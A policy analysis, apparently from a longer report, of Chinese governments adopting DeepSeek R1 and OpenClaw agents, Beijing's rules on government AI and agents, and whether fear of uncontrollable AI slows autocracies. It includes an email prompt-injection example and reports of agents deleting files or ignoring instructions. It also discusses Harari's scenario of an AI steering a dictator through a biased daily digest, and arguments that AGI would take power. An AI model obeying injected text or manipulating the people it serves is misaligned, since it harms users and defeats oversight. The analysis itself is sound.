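DeepSeek's paper reported in January 2025 that R1 scored low on short factual questions, so this weakness was public when offices installed the model. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, but published that rating only in September, in the peer-reviewed version of the paper. Neither result shows how often R1 would be wrong in government work, which also depends on how good the office's knowledge base is and how well the software searches it. To find out, an office would have to test the system on several hundred real questions and ask specialists to mark the answers.

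The closest published figure is Shenzhen's claim that its chatbot is almost 90% accurate, which would mean that slightly more than one in ten answers is wrong. That might be tolerable for questions about opening hours, but a wrong answer about a benefit could make someone miss the deadline, which is much more serious.

Ordinary users also reported faults, including one who wrote on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, on 3 February that DeepSeek made more errors than other models. This is an anecdote, but it shows people were already discussing the problem while the first cities were installing R1. In late March China Brief noted no widespread reports of outages or failures in government services that used the model. This is fairly good evidence that outages were not widespread, because residents notice them at once. It is much weaker evidence about wrong answers, because a resident who brings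 the wrong documents to a counter may never learn that a chatbot caused the mistake.

Some of the clearest warnings appeared in China's official media. In a Xinhua report that local newspapers printed on 21 February, a grassroots official asked whether a program that hallucinates could understand what ordinary people wanted, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. Zhan Jianfeng, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, said human review was indispensable because AI might invent content and could not bear responsibility. He added that policies often change quickly, while a model needs retraining and testing before it reflects the changes. Retrieval reduces this problem if someone keeps the knowledge base current.

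Xinhua wrote that China urgently needed a new ethical and regulatory framework for security, liability and privacy. Chen Jiaxi, a professor at a training college for officials in Shenzhen, wanted government departments to set up strict ethics reviews and data security systems. The People's Zhongke paper, from the same period, also called for better oversight.

On 27 March the Party newspaper of Langfang, a city near Beijing, advised readers to rely on AI without becoming dependent on it ("要依靠不依赖"). It argued that people who embraced the technology would become stronger, but that AI could only catch up with human thought, not surpass it. The advice is sound even if the prediction is wrong, because an official who stops reading case files loses the ability to notice a bad summary, however capable the model is.

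All of these critics supported government use of AI in principle. The official press published their worries about errors and responsibility during the same weeks as the announcements, but these worries do not seem to have slowed the rush to adopt DeepSeek much.

### What was missing

The adopters mentioned no common test that a system had to pass before it went live. Shenzhen described tests of its own, and the reports on Ordos and Longgang mention none. Hunan's rules for its section of the external network come closest to a common test, since they require a security assessment before a new system offers services to the public. But a security assessment need not check whether the answers are correct, and a tool used only by officials might not need one. The central government issued its guidelines for large models in government on 10 October 2025, nearly nine months after R1's release.

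There was also no sign that local governments shared a system for reporting incidents. Futian's rules provided for monitoring and emergency response within the district. If its document assistant invented a regulation, officials in Ordos might not hear about it, even though they used the same model. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because the same fault can appear in many aircraft. Dozens of cities were running identical copies of R1, so they had a similar reason to share reports.

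Police bureaus disclosed even less. The reports on DeepSeek in Chengdu and Weiyuan mention no tests, human guardians, or rules on when an officer may act on the model's output. The bureaus may have had internal rules that they did not publish. Chinese legal scholars had already raised concerns about human control of police automation. Shi Lidong, a law professor at Soochow University, studied older systems in *自动化行政中的人工干预机制* (2022) and concluded that automated equipment had come to dominate both officers and the public, which he called "technological despotism". He proposed building human intervention into the systems' design and the legal rules for their use.

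Zhang Qingbo, a law professor in Wuhan, makes more specific demands for government as a whole in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*. He wants limits on what automated systems may decide, audits and human checks for accuracy, a right for people to refuse an automated decision, and a chance for them to be heard during the procedure. The safeguards that adopters described in early 2025 mostly protected the government's data and specified which official was responsible. They did not give residents a right to know that officials had used a model in their case, or to ask for a person to handle it instead.

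## What did the central government require afterwards?

Central rules for large models in government came on 10 October 2025, eight months after Suzhou and Longgang announced their systems. The Cyberspace Administration of China wrote them with the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. These 2025 Guidelines fill several gaps left by the first adopters. Departments must now test a model's output before launch, keep logs of its use and report safety incidents, but the Guidelines are much vaguer about who enforces these requirements.

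The opening paragraph of the Guidelines offers departments at all levels a "work orientation and basic reference". The English translation uses "shall" repeatedly, but the Guidelines set no penalties or deadlines. Some passages restate rules that already bind officials, such as the secrecy rules and the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. An official who ignores the rest may annoy a superior, which matters in a Party career, but the superior could take a long time to notice. The Guidelines don't recommend a supplier or mention DeepSeek.

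### The approved uses

Departments may choose from 13 "reference scenarios", in four groups:

- Public services: answering questions, helping with applications, and finding the people or companies that qualify for a policy.
- Social governance: inspection patrols, assisted law enforcement and supervision, and market risk prediction.
- Office work: drafting documents, finding information, and assigning tasks.
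- Support for decisions: disaster warnings, emergency response, policy assessment, and project reviews.

Local governments were already doing much of this by October 2025, so the central government's list approved most of their rapid adoption of DeepSeek after the fact. The list was also useful to companies selling to governments. All 13 uses reappear in Alibaba Cloud's *数字政府2.0* ("Digital Government 2.0"), a set of slides from March 2026.

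Under assisted law enforcement, a system may record case data as officers work, look for clues, write case reports, find the relevant law and similar precedents, and recommend how to handle the case. Recommending how to handle a case goes well beyond the legal lookup that the Nanchang officers described. The Guidelines very probably apply to the police, because a public security bureau is a department of its local government. However, they don't mention the police, and in Chinese usage law enforcement also covers market inspectors and urban management officers. The Guidelines contain no extra safeguard for systems whose mistakes could lead to someone being detained.

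The 13 listed uses include forecasting market trouble and natural disasters, but not crime. The patrol entry mostly concerns bridges, gas pipes and drains, but it also includes using cameras and drones to detect "anomalous behavior", which could cover a good deal of ordinary surveillance. The list gives only the main examples, so a bureau that predicts theft would not be breaking any rule in the text.

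### What "supportive" means

The Guidelines require departments to keep large models in a "supportive" (辅助型) role and define the boundaries of their use. This is their closest equivalent to Futian's rule that a named person must confirm any output before it takes effect. But they don't specify which decisions only a person may make, or how closely an official must review a recommendation before signing it. The entry on assigning tasks combines "assisted distribution" with "intelligent order dispatching", so it is unclear whether a clerk must approve the department that a model picks for a resident's complaint.

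The requirements are firmer for systems that interact with the public. The interface must display a prominent warning about the model's limits, and the department must label the model's output, so residents using a chatbot should know that its answers are machine-generated. However, residents have no right to know when an official has used a model to prepare a decision on their benefits.

Departments must also review public answers for accuracy, but they can choose how. The Guidelines suggest human review, automatic risk controls, and cross-checking by several models. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. The chance that both are wrong on the same question is

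$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' errors. If the errors are independent, both models fail on 1% of questions. With a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for models trained on similar text, they fail together on 5.5%. Some of those cases will still come to light because the two wrong answers differ. But if both models read the same repealed regulation in the knowledge base, they will agree on the same mistake.

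Cross-checking also creates work. If the models' errors are independent, exactly one model is wrong on 18% of questions. Somebody then has to decide which one is wrong, or the chatbot has to decline to answer. An office that chose cross-checking to save staff may therefore still need them.

### Filing, tests and logs

For common uses such as chatbots and drafting, departments should adopt only market-tested products that the developer has filed with the cyberspace regulator. For specialised work, including law enforcement, they may train their own models on specialist data. The guidance on specialised work doesn't mention filing, so the rule is stricter for drafting than for law enforcement. If DeepSeek did file a product, it is unclear whether a copy of R1 that a city has downloaded and altered still counts as that product.

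The Guidelines require a department to test the algorithm, the software's functions, the connected data, the system's vulnerability to attack and the content the model generates before launch. Testing the content matters most, because the tests Shenzhen announced in February 2025 didn't obviously cover it. The Guidelines set no pass mark and leave common standards for later, so an office could comply by testing the model on 50 easy questions.

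Departments must keep logs and audit them regularly. The logs would let an investigator find out what a model had recommended in a disputed case, which was often impossible to tell from the early announcements. The text does not provide for an outside auditor, so departments in effect audit themselves.

An industry standard had addressed some of the same issues in July. The Internet Society of China's *General Technical and Application Support Capability Requirements for Government Large Models* (2025) requires systems to support filed models, keep complete audit logs and refuse questions beyond their abilities. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, drafted it with more than two dozen companies, including firms that sell these systems, such as Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu and Inspur.

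Chinese standards distinguish between requirements (应, "must") and recommendations (宜, "should"). The standard requires operators to maintain an up-to-date library of sensitive words, but only recommends a procedure for checking that the government's knowledge base is accurate. It also defines "hallucination control" as controlling and manipulating an AI system by technical means. This is much broader than stopping the system from inventing regulations, and the definition may not have been written with false answers in mind.

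### Secrets

The Guidelines' section on secrecy requires officials to keep state secrets, internal work secrets and other sensitive information out of unclassified models, and to install "guardrails" that stop people from typing them in. These duties last until the office retires the system. Offices may also use models in classified systems, but must introduce them "steadily" and on the secrecy authority's terms.

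One provision in the Cyberspace Administration of China's document warns departments that combining pieces of harmless information can reveal a secret nobody entered. For example, a duty roster, a fuel order and a list of patrol times may each be harmless, but someone using a model that can search all three could work out when a site has no guards. The same document tells departments to pool data and share high-quality datasets, which makes this kind of aggregation more likely. It does not offer a method for deciding when the benefit of a larger dataset is worth that risk.

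The Guidelines are also less strict than Ordos and Longgang were about where a model runs. Under them, a department should use computing power and models available over the internet if it can prevent leaks. The central government seems to have decided that keeping everything on the government's own network was too expensive to require everywhere.

### Counties lose their own models

Counties and lower levels of government should "in principle" use the computing and models of the government above them instead of building their own. Expense also explains this rule, which could do more than any other to reverse the rush to adopt DeepSeek. Prefectures must follow their province's requirements. Provinces may run models centrally and offer them over the e-government external network, with a single ledger of the models, data and computing in their territory.

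Urban districts have the same rank as counties in this system, so under the rule Longgang and Futian would have had to wait for Shenzhen in February 2025, and two of the best-known early deployments would not have existed in the same form. The rule would also cover the county police in Weiyuan, who had announced their own platform. A shared model is cheaper, and one team can correct an error for everyone. But until the team corrects it, the error affects everyone at once, so the lack of an accuracy standard matters more when a model is shared.

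Other provisions seem to respond to problems from the spring of 2025. To avoid "digital formalism", departments must not blindly chase technological leadership, build duplicate systems, or force staff to use them. The last rule appears to cover the Guangxi county secretary's order that his cadres download DeepSeek.

The Guidelines also propose that companies run the systems and governments pay according to use. This could produce a record of how much officials use the model, which the announcements of February and March did not provide. An office that paid only for queries would have less reason to buy a server for display, although officials could still run unnecessary queries to impress their superiors.

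### The provisions sorted by danger

| Danger | Main provisions | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Keep secrets out of unclassified models; control access; manage secrecy until the system retires | How to judge the risk from pooled data |
| False or politically unacceptable output | Filed models for common uses; warnings and labels; review of public answers; rules on what to refuse; help from news media in vetting training data | Human review is one option among several; no accuracy threshold |
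| Waste and fragmentation | Shared models for counties; provincial platforms; no forced use; performance evaluation | "In principle" allows exceptions |
| Outside attack | Detect prompt injection and attempts to exhaust computing resources; test for vulnerabilities; share threat information | Common tests still to come |
| Loss of control | None by name; the supportive role, monitoring and emergency plans would help | No required off switch; no list of decisions reserved for people |

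No provision deals directly with loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the will of those in charge and they cannot stop or correct it. Several provisions would help if it happened, since an office that limits a model's access and watches its behaviour has a better chance of stopping it. But the stated reasons for those measures are hacking, leaks and wrong answers.

This omission is reasonable for R1 as a writing tool. A text model that drafts a circular on request has very little opportunity to resist anyone, and an official can close the program. The omission is harder to defend given that the Guidelines also encourage departments to explore AI agents, which act through software tools without a person approving each step, and embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines. They cover both in one sentence and add no safeguards for either.

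### A target for adoption and a warning about control

Two other central documents, with competing aims, came out in the seven weeks before the Guidelines. On 26 August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published its Opinions on the "AI+" initiative, addressed to every province and ministry. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents must exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Opinions don't define that rate, so it is unclear what the 70% is a share of. Even so, officials can report a number to their superiors more easily than a promise to be careful.

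The Opinions call for government AI to advance in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". They also promote its use to warn of public security threats and to manage public security generally, and describe a future safety system made up of people, "digital humans" and intelligent robots. Another clause calls for better rules on tolerating failed trials, which should reassure officials whose chatbots do badly.

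The cabinet's plan addresses risk mainly in the last of its 14 numbered policy items. That item covers hallucinations, bias and models whose workings nobody can explain, and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The wording follows Xi Jinping's remarks to a Politburo study session in April 2025, when he spoke of "unprecedented risk and challenges" and the need to keep AI controllable, according to Geopolitical Monitor. The plan gives much less space to these risks than to the list of industries to transform.

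The National Development and Reform Commission coordinates the AI+ initiative and co-wrote the 2025 Guidelines, so it is responsible both for speeding up adoption and for restraining it in government offices. The adoption targets come from a higher authority than the cautions, and only the targets are numerical.

Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in mid-September. It puts more emphasis on possible disasters than the first version, released a year earlier. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly 30 risks in it, including extremists' access to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control comes first in an appendix of principles, under which people should make the final decision at critical stages and developers should provide "circuit breakers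 and one-click control" for extreme situations.

The Framework also covers open-weight models, which the first version had not discussed in depth. A defect in a freely available model can spread to every system built on it. Dozens of Chinese cities had taken on roughly this risk by installing R1. The Framework proposes only that such defects be assessed more thoroughly, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

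Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, thought the core aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. He called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the regulator's website, China Daily (2025) reports. Its publication there suggests that the idea had official backing. It doesn't show that the idea affected government offices, because the Framework is not binding, and less than a month later the same regulator issued the Guidelines without mentioning loss of control.

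The regulator may have thought that loss of control was a problem for companies that train advanced models, and that a city's document assistant was too limited to raise it. Or it may have thought the word "supportive" was enough. It isn't clear from the published texts. Within four months of the first Framework, one of the two bodies behind version 2.0 released a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect, so version 2.0 may yet lead to binding requirements for suppliers. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk, in both its statements and its actions.

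### OpenClaw reaches government offices

These arrangements were tested in March 2026, when OpenClaw, an AI agent created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, became a craze in China. It connects a language model to a user's files, messages and apps so it can carry out tasks by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 1,000 people lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen one Friday to have it installed on their laptops. By mid-March, China had about 85,000 active copies and the United States 48,900, according to a security company's count cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*.

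An agent is riskier than a chatbot because it combines access to private data, contact with the outside world and exposure to text from strangers. Suppose an official's agent reads her inbox, and a stranger emails her the sentence "forward the latest budget file to this address". If the agent treats this as an instruction, it can send the file, whereas a chatbot that made the same mistake could at worst write a bad reply.

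On 11 March, Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that government agencies and state companies had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), which carries the full story, reported that some employees could not use it on office computers, or on personal phones connected to the company network. Other notices only required approval in advance. Several recipients had to report existing installations to their superiors for checks and possible removal. One person said that the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

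All of this comes from unnamed people with knowledge of the notices, and the two authorities that Bloomberg contacted did not immediately respond. The Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* is therefore too strong. The public part of the response, which is easier to confirm, included security advice from the industry ministry's vulnerability database and a separate warning from the central bank about AI in finance.

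Bloomberg's report also mentions Beijing's concern about "a loss of control over a potentially ground-breaking technology". It illustrates this with the Party's earlier campaign against Alibaba and other internet companies that had gathered too much data and influence. The concern in that comparison is that the Party could lose its hold over an industry, so the phrase is not evidence of concern about an AI agent that nobody can stop.

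Local governments were meanwhile adopting the software. The day after Bloomberg's report, *Local governments in China adopt OpenClaw-based AI 'agent' for administrative work* (Zhang, 2026) described an OpenClaw-based assistant in Yixing, in Jiangsu province, that processes documents, analyses public feedback and helps departments coordinate. Shaoxing, in Zhejiang, had installed one for document analysis, compliance checks and planning. Futian's second generation of AI employees, which also uses OpenClaw, had started on 6 March.

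Shenzhen, Wuxi and Hefei announced large subsidies for startups building on OpenClaw, according to Mint's *China’s OpenClaw Frenzy Tests Xi’s Approach to Regulate AI*. In the same month, clerks working for these cities could need permission to install the program.

These policies don't necessarily contradict each other. Bloomberg describes the notices as covering software that employees installed on office devices and phones. Yixing ran its system locally, and a city that controls the server can limit which files an agent opens and whether it can reach the internet. Such limits remove much of the danger in the email example. They don't stop an agent from damaging files it has permission to change, and Chinese users had already complained of agents that deleted documents or didn't follow instructions.

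### Rules for agents

National policy on agents followed on 8 May 2026, less than two months after the notices. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists the issuers as the industry ministry and the two bodies that issued the 2025 Guidelines. After the DeepSeek rush began, the central government had taken eight months to issue rules on large models in government. It may have reacted faster this time because OpenClaw was foreign and could act on private data, though officials had probably started drafting before the craze.

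The new Implementation Opinions go further on control than the Guidelines. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, they sort decisions into those only the user may take, those an agent may take with the user's authorisation, and those it may take alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent does and the final say over it. The Opinions also call for tools that can detect, block and reverse an agent's improper actions, and list "loss of operational control" among the risks to guard against.

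The phrase appears in a list with poisoned data, privacy leaks, tampering and software flaws. In that context, it could equally mean that a hacker takes over the agent or that the agent ignores its owner. The proposed defences would help in both cases.

It is also unclear who counts as a "user". When Futian's agent checks a company's application for a hygiene licence, the user is presumably the official rather than the company, so the official would have the right to know and to decide. Unless later rules define the term more broadly, the people whose applications an agent handles gain little from these protections.

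Under the Opinions, regulators in sensitive sectors are to decide which uses they will allow, and may require filing, testing and product recalls. The Opinions also support mandatory standards in public security, among other fields. These measures are stronger than anything in the 2025 Guidelines, but they depend on further decisions. According to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026), in June China adopted its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives them "digital ID cards". An ID helps investigators trace which agent took an action, but doesn't prevent the action.

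Geopolitechs describes the overall approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts think foreign fears of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or switch it off. This is a good answer for an agent with a narrow job, but it gets weaker as governments connect agents to more databases, because an agent needs wide permissions to be useful across departments and each new connection makes switching it off more disruptive.

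### Signs of enforcement

The best evidence that governments are following the rule against duplicate models comes from Zhejiang province. According to sales slides from Alibaba Cloud, a supplier, the province provides the basic models, and its cities and departments connect to them, adapt them and build applications. In principle, they do not build the same thing again. The provincial platform has several models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's own Qwen. The slides give no date for the arrangement, so Zhejiang may have planned it before the Guidelines came out. They also don't show whether any city had to give up a system it had already built.

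The rule appears to give county-level governments considerable freedom. Yixing and Futian both rank at that level, and both launched their own agent systems within five months of the Guidelines. They could be complying by running local software on a model that a higher government supplies. A wealthy district with a reputation for being first may also treat a rule that applies "in principle" as only weakly binding.

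Suppliers also seem to have more than a supporting role in mind for agents. In slides that the Fujian provincial government put on its website, Alibaba Cloud calls them "digital civil servants" that can answer enquiries, accept applications and even grant approvals. It also describes OpenClaw as productivity itself, not just a productivity tool. The slides date from the same month as the notices against installing OpenClaw.

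If Bloomberg's sources are right, those notices were the most forceful intervention of the period, because they required offices to declare what they had installed and submit to checks. They concerned one foreign program that staff could download themselves. The 2025 Guidelines set up no comparable declarations or checks for a DeepSeek system that a city bought, announced and put on its own network.

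The targets for adoption, by contrast, are numerical. Chongqing planned to develop more than 100 agents and at least 60 model applications for city management by 2027, according to Alibaba Cloud. The city's five-year plan, Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), adopts the State Council's target of more than 90% adoption of devices and agents by 2030. It also promises a largely complete system of safety governance by then, but sets no percentage for it. Officials can use these targets to check whether they are building agents on schedule, but not whether the agents give correct answers.

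## Why would fear of uncontrollable AI make an autocracy slow to use it?

The claim that autocratic rulers will deploy AI slowly because they fear AI they cannot control rests on how much they stand to lose. A deposed dictator may go to prison or die, while a prime minister who loses an election can usually live in peace and run again. If AI carries even a small risk of removing a ruler from power, a dictator has a much stronger reason than a prime minister to wait.

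Suppose that an AI system would bring a ruler a benefit $B$, and that he believes it will cost him his power, a loss of $L$, with probability $p$. He holds back if

$$pL > B$$

If losing power to an uncontrollable AI would be 1,000 times as bad for a ruler as the benefit of using AI is good, he should hold back whenever he thinks the chance of losing power is above 0.1%. Arguments that fear will slow an autocracy's use of AI mostly try to show that the loss would be large and the danger is real. But a ruler acts on the danger he believes in, which may be much smaller than the real one.

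The best-known arguments come from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the AI scientist Max Tegmark and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. None of them quite says that autocracies will be slow to adopt today's AI, so the claim that fear will slow them down is partly an inference from their arguments.

### Harari's puppet ruler

Dictators keep officials in line largely through fear. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Harari's 2024 book *Nexus*, regimes cannot control bots by frightening or punishing them. The threat of prison can deter an official or the people who built a program, but not the program itself.

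In SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about the book, Harari says that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor or a Soviet premier, but that their subordinates could always overthrow them or turn them into puppets. A ruler who lets AI systems filter his information and recommend his decisions puts those systems in much the same position as the subordinates.

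An AI system can capture a government more easily when one person holds most of the power. A system that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship, Harari says, it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual." For example, a language model might write a leader's daily digest from thousands of reports. If the digest mentions every failure of one capable minister and none of his successes, the leader may decide to dismiss him, and nobody will see signs of an AI takeover.

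Software is in some ways easier to control than a minister, because a ruler's technicians can copy it, test it on thousands of invented cases, read its logs and delete it. But the ruler then has to trust the technicians, who are subordinates too.

Even if these arguments are right that autocrats are vulnerable to AI, it doesn't follow that they will be slow to use it, and Harari seems more worried that they won't be. He calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", because a regime that treats its leader as infallible may come to treat an algorithm the same way. In remarks published by archive.tw, he says that all an algorithm still needs to take over is enough trust from the people at the top. He means this as a warning, not a prediction, but if he is right, a dictatorship could adopt AI very quickly and regret it later.

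Harari also sees good reasons for rulers to want AI. The Soviet Union worked badly partly because officials at the centre could not process all the information that reached them, and AI might be able to. Romania's communist secret police, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers but still could not watch everyone all the time. Surveillance with cameras, phones and AI needs far fewer people. A review in the Deccan Herald describes AI, on Harari's account, as both useful and risky for totalitarian regimes, since a surveillance system strong enough to make resistance impossible could also act against the autocrat's interests.

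A ruler who saw this danger could set up institutions to check the AI. Harari notes that such institutions might also limit the ruler's own power, which is presumably why the ruler does not have them already. A ruler who refuses to create them must either use AI without proper checks or do without it. The claim that fear would slow adoption assumes the ruler will do without it, but that does not follow from Harari's argument.

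### Musk's warning to Beijing

Tegmark and Musk apply a similar argument to China and to much more powerful AI. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in developing advanced AI. He told CNBC, in a report carried by Newsio as *China's AI balancing act* (2024), that people are much closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to working out how to control it. AGI is roughly AI that can outsmart humans, so a government that built it would therefore lose power to it. The Chinese government wants to stay in control, so it would have a reason not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist.

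In Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024), Tegmark said that no government has an incentive to build AGI that takes away its power. That reasoning applies to democracies as well as to autocracies like China. Concluding that autocracies in particular will be cautious requires a further claim, such as Harari's point that they are easier to capture, or that their rulers have more to lose.

Tegmark also calls the race to AGI a "hopium war", driven by a delusional hope that people can control the result. If he is right, the leaders in the race believe that $p$ is close to zero and will keep going however large the real danger is. His explanation is therefore a reason to doubt that fear will stop the race.

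Tegmark cites a story he heard from Musk as evidence that Chinese leaders can be persuaded. In the story, Musk told Chinese officials in early 2023 that if somebody built AGI, a superintelligence would control China instead of the Communist Party. Some of the officials had not thought about this and reacted strongly, and less than a month later China published its first AI regulations. Musk gave a milder account in July 2023, according to the South China Morning Post. He said he had warned senior leaders that a digital superintelligence could usurp the Party's power, and he thought the warning had "resonated".

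Musk probably did give the warning, but the dates do not support the claim that it led to the regulations. He was in China for three days at the end of May and, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023), left on 1 June. The draft rules for generative AI had been public since April, and the final version, published six weeks after he left, was softer. China had also regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022. His warning could have prompted the generative AI rules only if he gave it at an earlier meeting that he left out of his own account.

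In the same CNBC report, Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, replied that she "would not count on China to limit its own AI capabilities" out of fear for Party rule, because similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while building a regulatory system to limit what the technology could do at home.

Schaefer's reply is stronger against Tegmark's argument about whether China will build very capable AI than against the fear claim, which is about how quickly the state will put AI to use. She expects China to build such systems, but she also expects limits on the speed of adoption. Her comparison with the internet also fits some dangers better than others. The Party learned to censor what people wrote online, but a website does not pursue aims of its own, so that experience is weak evidence about software that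 might.

### Four different fears

Writers who say that Beijing is afraid of AI can mean several different fears, and each would lead a ruler to restrict quite different uses.

| Fear | What a fearful ruler would restrict | What he could still allow |
|---|---|---|
| A model says forbidden things | Public chatbots that have not passed political tests | Drafting, sorting and search by officials |
| It leaks secrets, or makes the state depend on outsiders | Foreign models, outside servers, travel by developers | Chinese models on government machines |
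| Officials or intruders turn it against the leadership | Access to sensitive databases, separate local systems, use without logs | Central systems with few users and close auditing |
| It acts on its own | Agents with wide permissions, automatic control of weapons or infrastructure, training of more capable models | Text tools that an official can simply close |

Only the last row is about AI that nobody can control. In the other rows, the danger comes from people: a citizen who reads the wrong answer, a foreign intelligence service, or an ambitious police chief whose software for mapping suspects' phone contacts could also map the mayor's. These fears may matter more to an autocrat from day to day, but they do not give him the same reason to adopt AI slowly. A ruler who worries about depending on foreigners might even install a domestic model sooner.

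Some measures address more than one fear, so it is risky to infer a ruler's motive from a single rule. For example, an investigator can use logs to find a disloyal official, and an engineer can use them to notice that an AI agent has done something nobody asked for.

### The fears Beijing acts on

The fear that AI will produce forbidden speech has the longest record. Singer and Sheehan report that Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, was open only to invited users at its release in March 2023. The regulator's strict draft rules came a month later, so they did not cause that restriction, though a company that expected strict rules would have had reason to be careful. The final rules still required developers to go through a demanding process before releasing a model to the public. Specialist teams from the regulator audited models and looked closely at how often they gave acceptable answers to politically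 sensitive questions.

This process seems to have slowed developers less over time. They filed 64 generative AI services with the regulator in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The rules took effect only in mid-August 2023, so the annual totals exaggerate the rise. If all 64 were filed after that date, the monthly rate rose from about 14 to about 20.

Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may also have decided that chatbots were less dangerous than they first thought. A chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user at a time, whereas a social media post on the same subject could reach millions. The argument is sensible, and it applies even more to an assistant that only civil servants can use.

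Fear of leaks has also led to restrictions, some of them on DeepSeek itself. Authorities in Zhejiang, the company's home province, reportedly screen investors before they can meet its leaders and have told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees have reportedly handed in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. These controls are severe for the people concerned, but they protect the company's knowledge and don't stop any office from using its model.

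According to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'*, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in the state-run magazine *China Cyberspace* in September 2026 that foreign actors could use deepfakes of senior officials to destabilise the country. He also warned that AI made cyberattacks cheaper and that foreign intelligence agencies could use it for large-scale espionage. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as sources of new cybersecurity risks. Beijing also worries about Chinese users typing sensitive information into foreign systems.

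Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) describes the same article as a warning that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten Party control. Nearly everything on Mint's list involves a human enemy using AI as a weapon, although "runaway" suggests AI that acts on its own. A US official told the newspaper that the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. That would be important if true, but the official was anonymous, was describing other people's private views, and spoke a week before Xi's visit to Washington.

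There is much less public evidence that Chinese leaders fear their own subordinates' use of AI, which is the danger closest to the one Harari describes. This is expected, because a leader who suspected his police chiefs would be unwise to say so publicly.

Evidence for the fourth fear has grown, mostly in speeches and official writing. Singer and Sheehan note that before late 2022, "AI safety" in China mostly meant content control. After that, more senior academics with close ties to the government began to argue for addressing catastrophic risks such as loss of human control. Officials took longer. The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks stalled. The American side brought some of its most technical experts, while the Chinese delegation was more focused on foreign affairs and had other priorities.

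Loss of control nevertheless appeared in the regulator's first safety framework that September and in its second a year later, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Xi spoke of unprecedented risks in April 2025, and The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that he has also warned that AI must not "spiral out of control". In July 2026 he said that it should "always remain under human control". These phrases could reflect real alarm or a Party leader's ordinary wish to control everything.

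The clearest statement of this fear came in November 2026 from *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The statement does not call for slowing down, and readers disagree about whether it signals a change of policy or only the journal's own view.

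What the leadership will give up to reduce these fears is a good measure of how much they matter. It has accepted slower product launches to keep chatbots politically safe, and restrictions on its best researchers to protect secrets. On loss of control, it had mostly just issued statements, at least until the May 2026 rules on agents. In The Star's report, Scott Singer drew a similar contrast between California, which requires companies to plan for the possibility that an AI system could exceed human control, and China, whose rules focus more on information control and data protection.

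### When Beijing loosens and tightens

Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. Fear of the technology plays a smaller part in this cycle.

From 2017 to early 2020, China's leaders thought the country had to catch up. They set ambitious targets, wrote few rules and encouraged investment. Chinese startups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The government also began to deploy AI surveillance widely.

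Confidence then rose. Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. Between 2020 and late 2022, officials halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Chinese leaders now thought they were behind again, and the economy was weak, with youth unemployment at 21.3% by June 2023. The government softened its rules for generative AI, gave the economic planning agency more influence over AI policy, and put off a comprehensive AI law. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the new mood in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

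Her phrase points to a gap in the fear claim. The inequality above treats waiting as safe, but a ruler may think that a weak economy or a stronger rival could also bring him down. If $q$ is the probability that he loses power by waiting, and $p$ is now the probability that he loses it after deploying AI, he holds back only if

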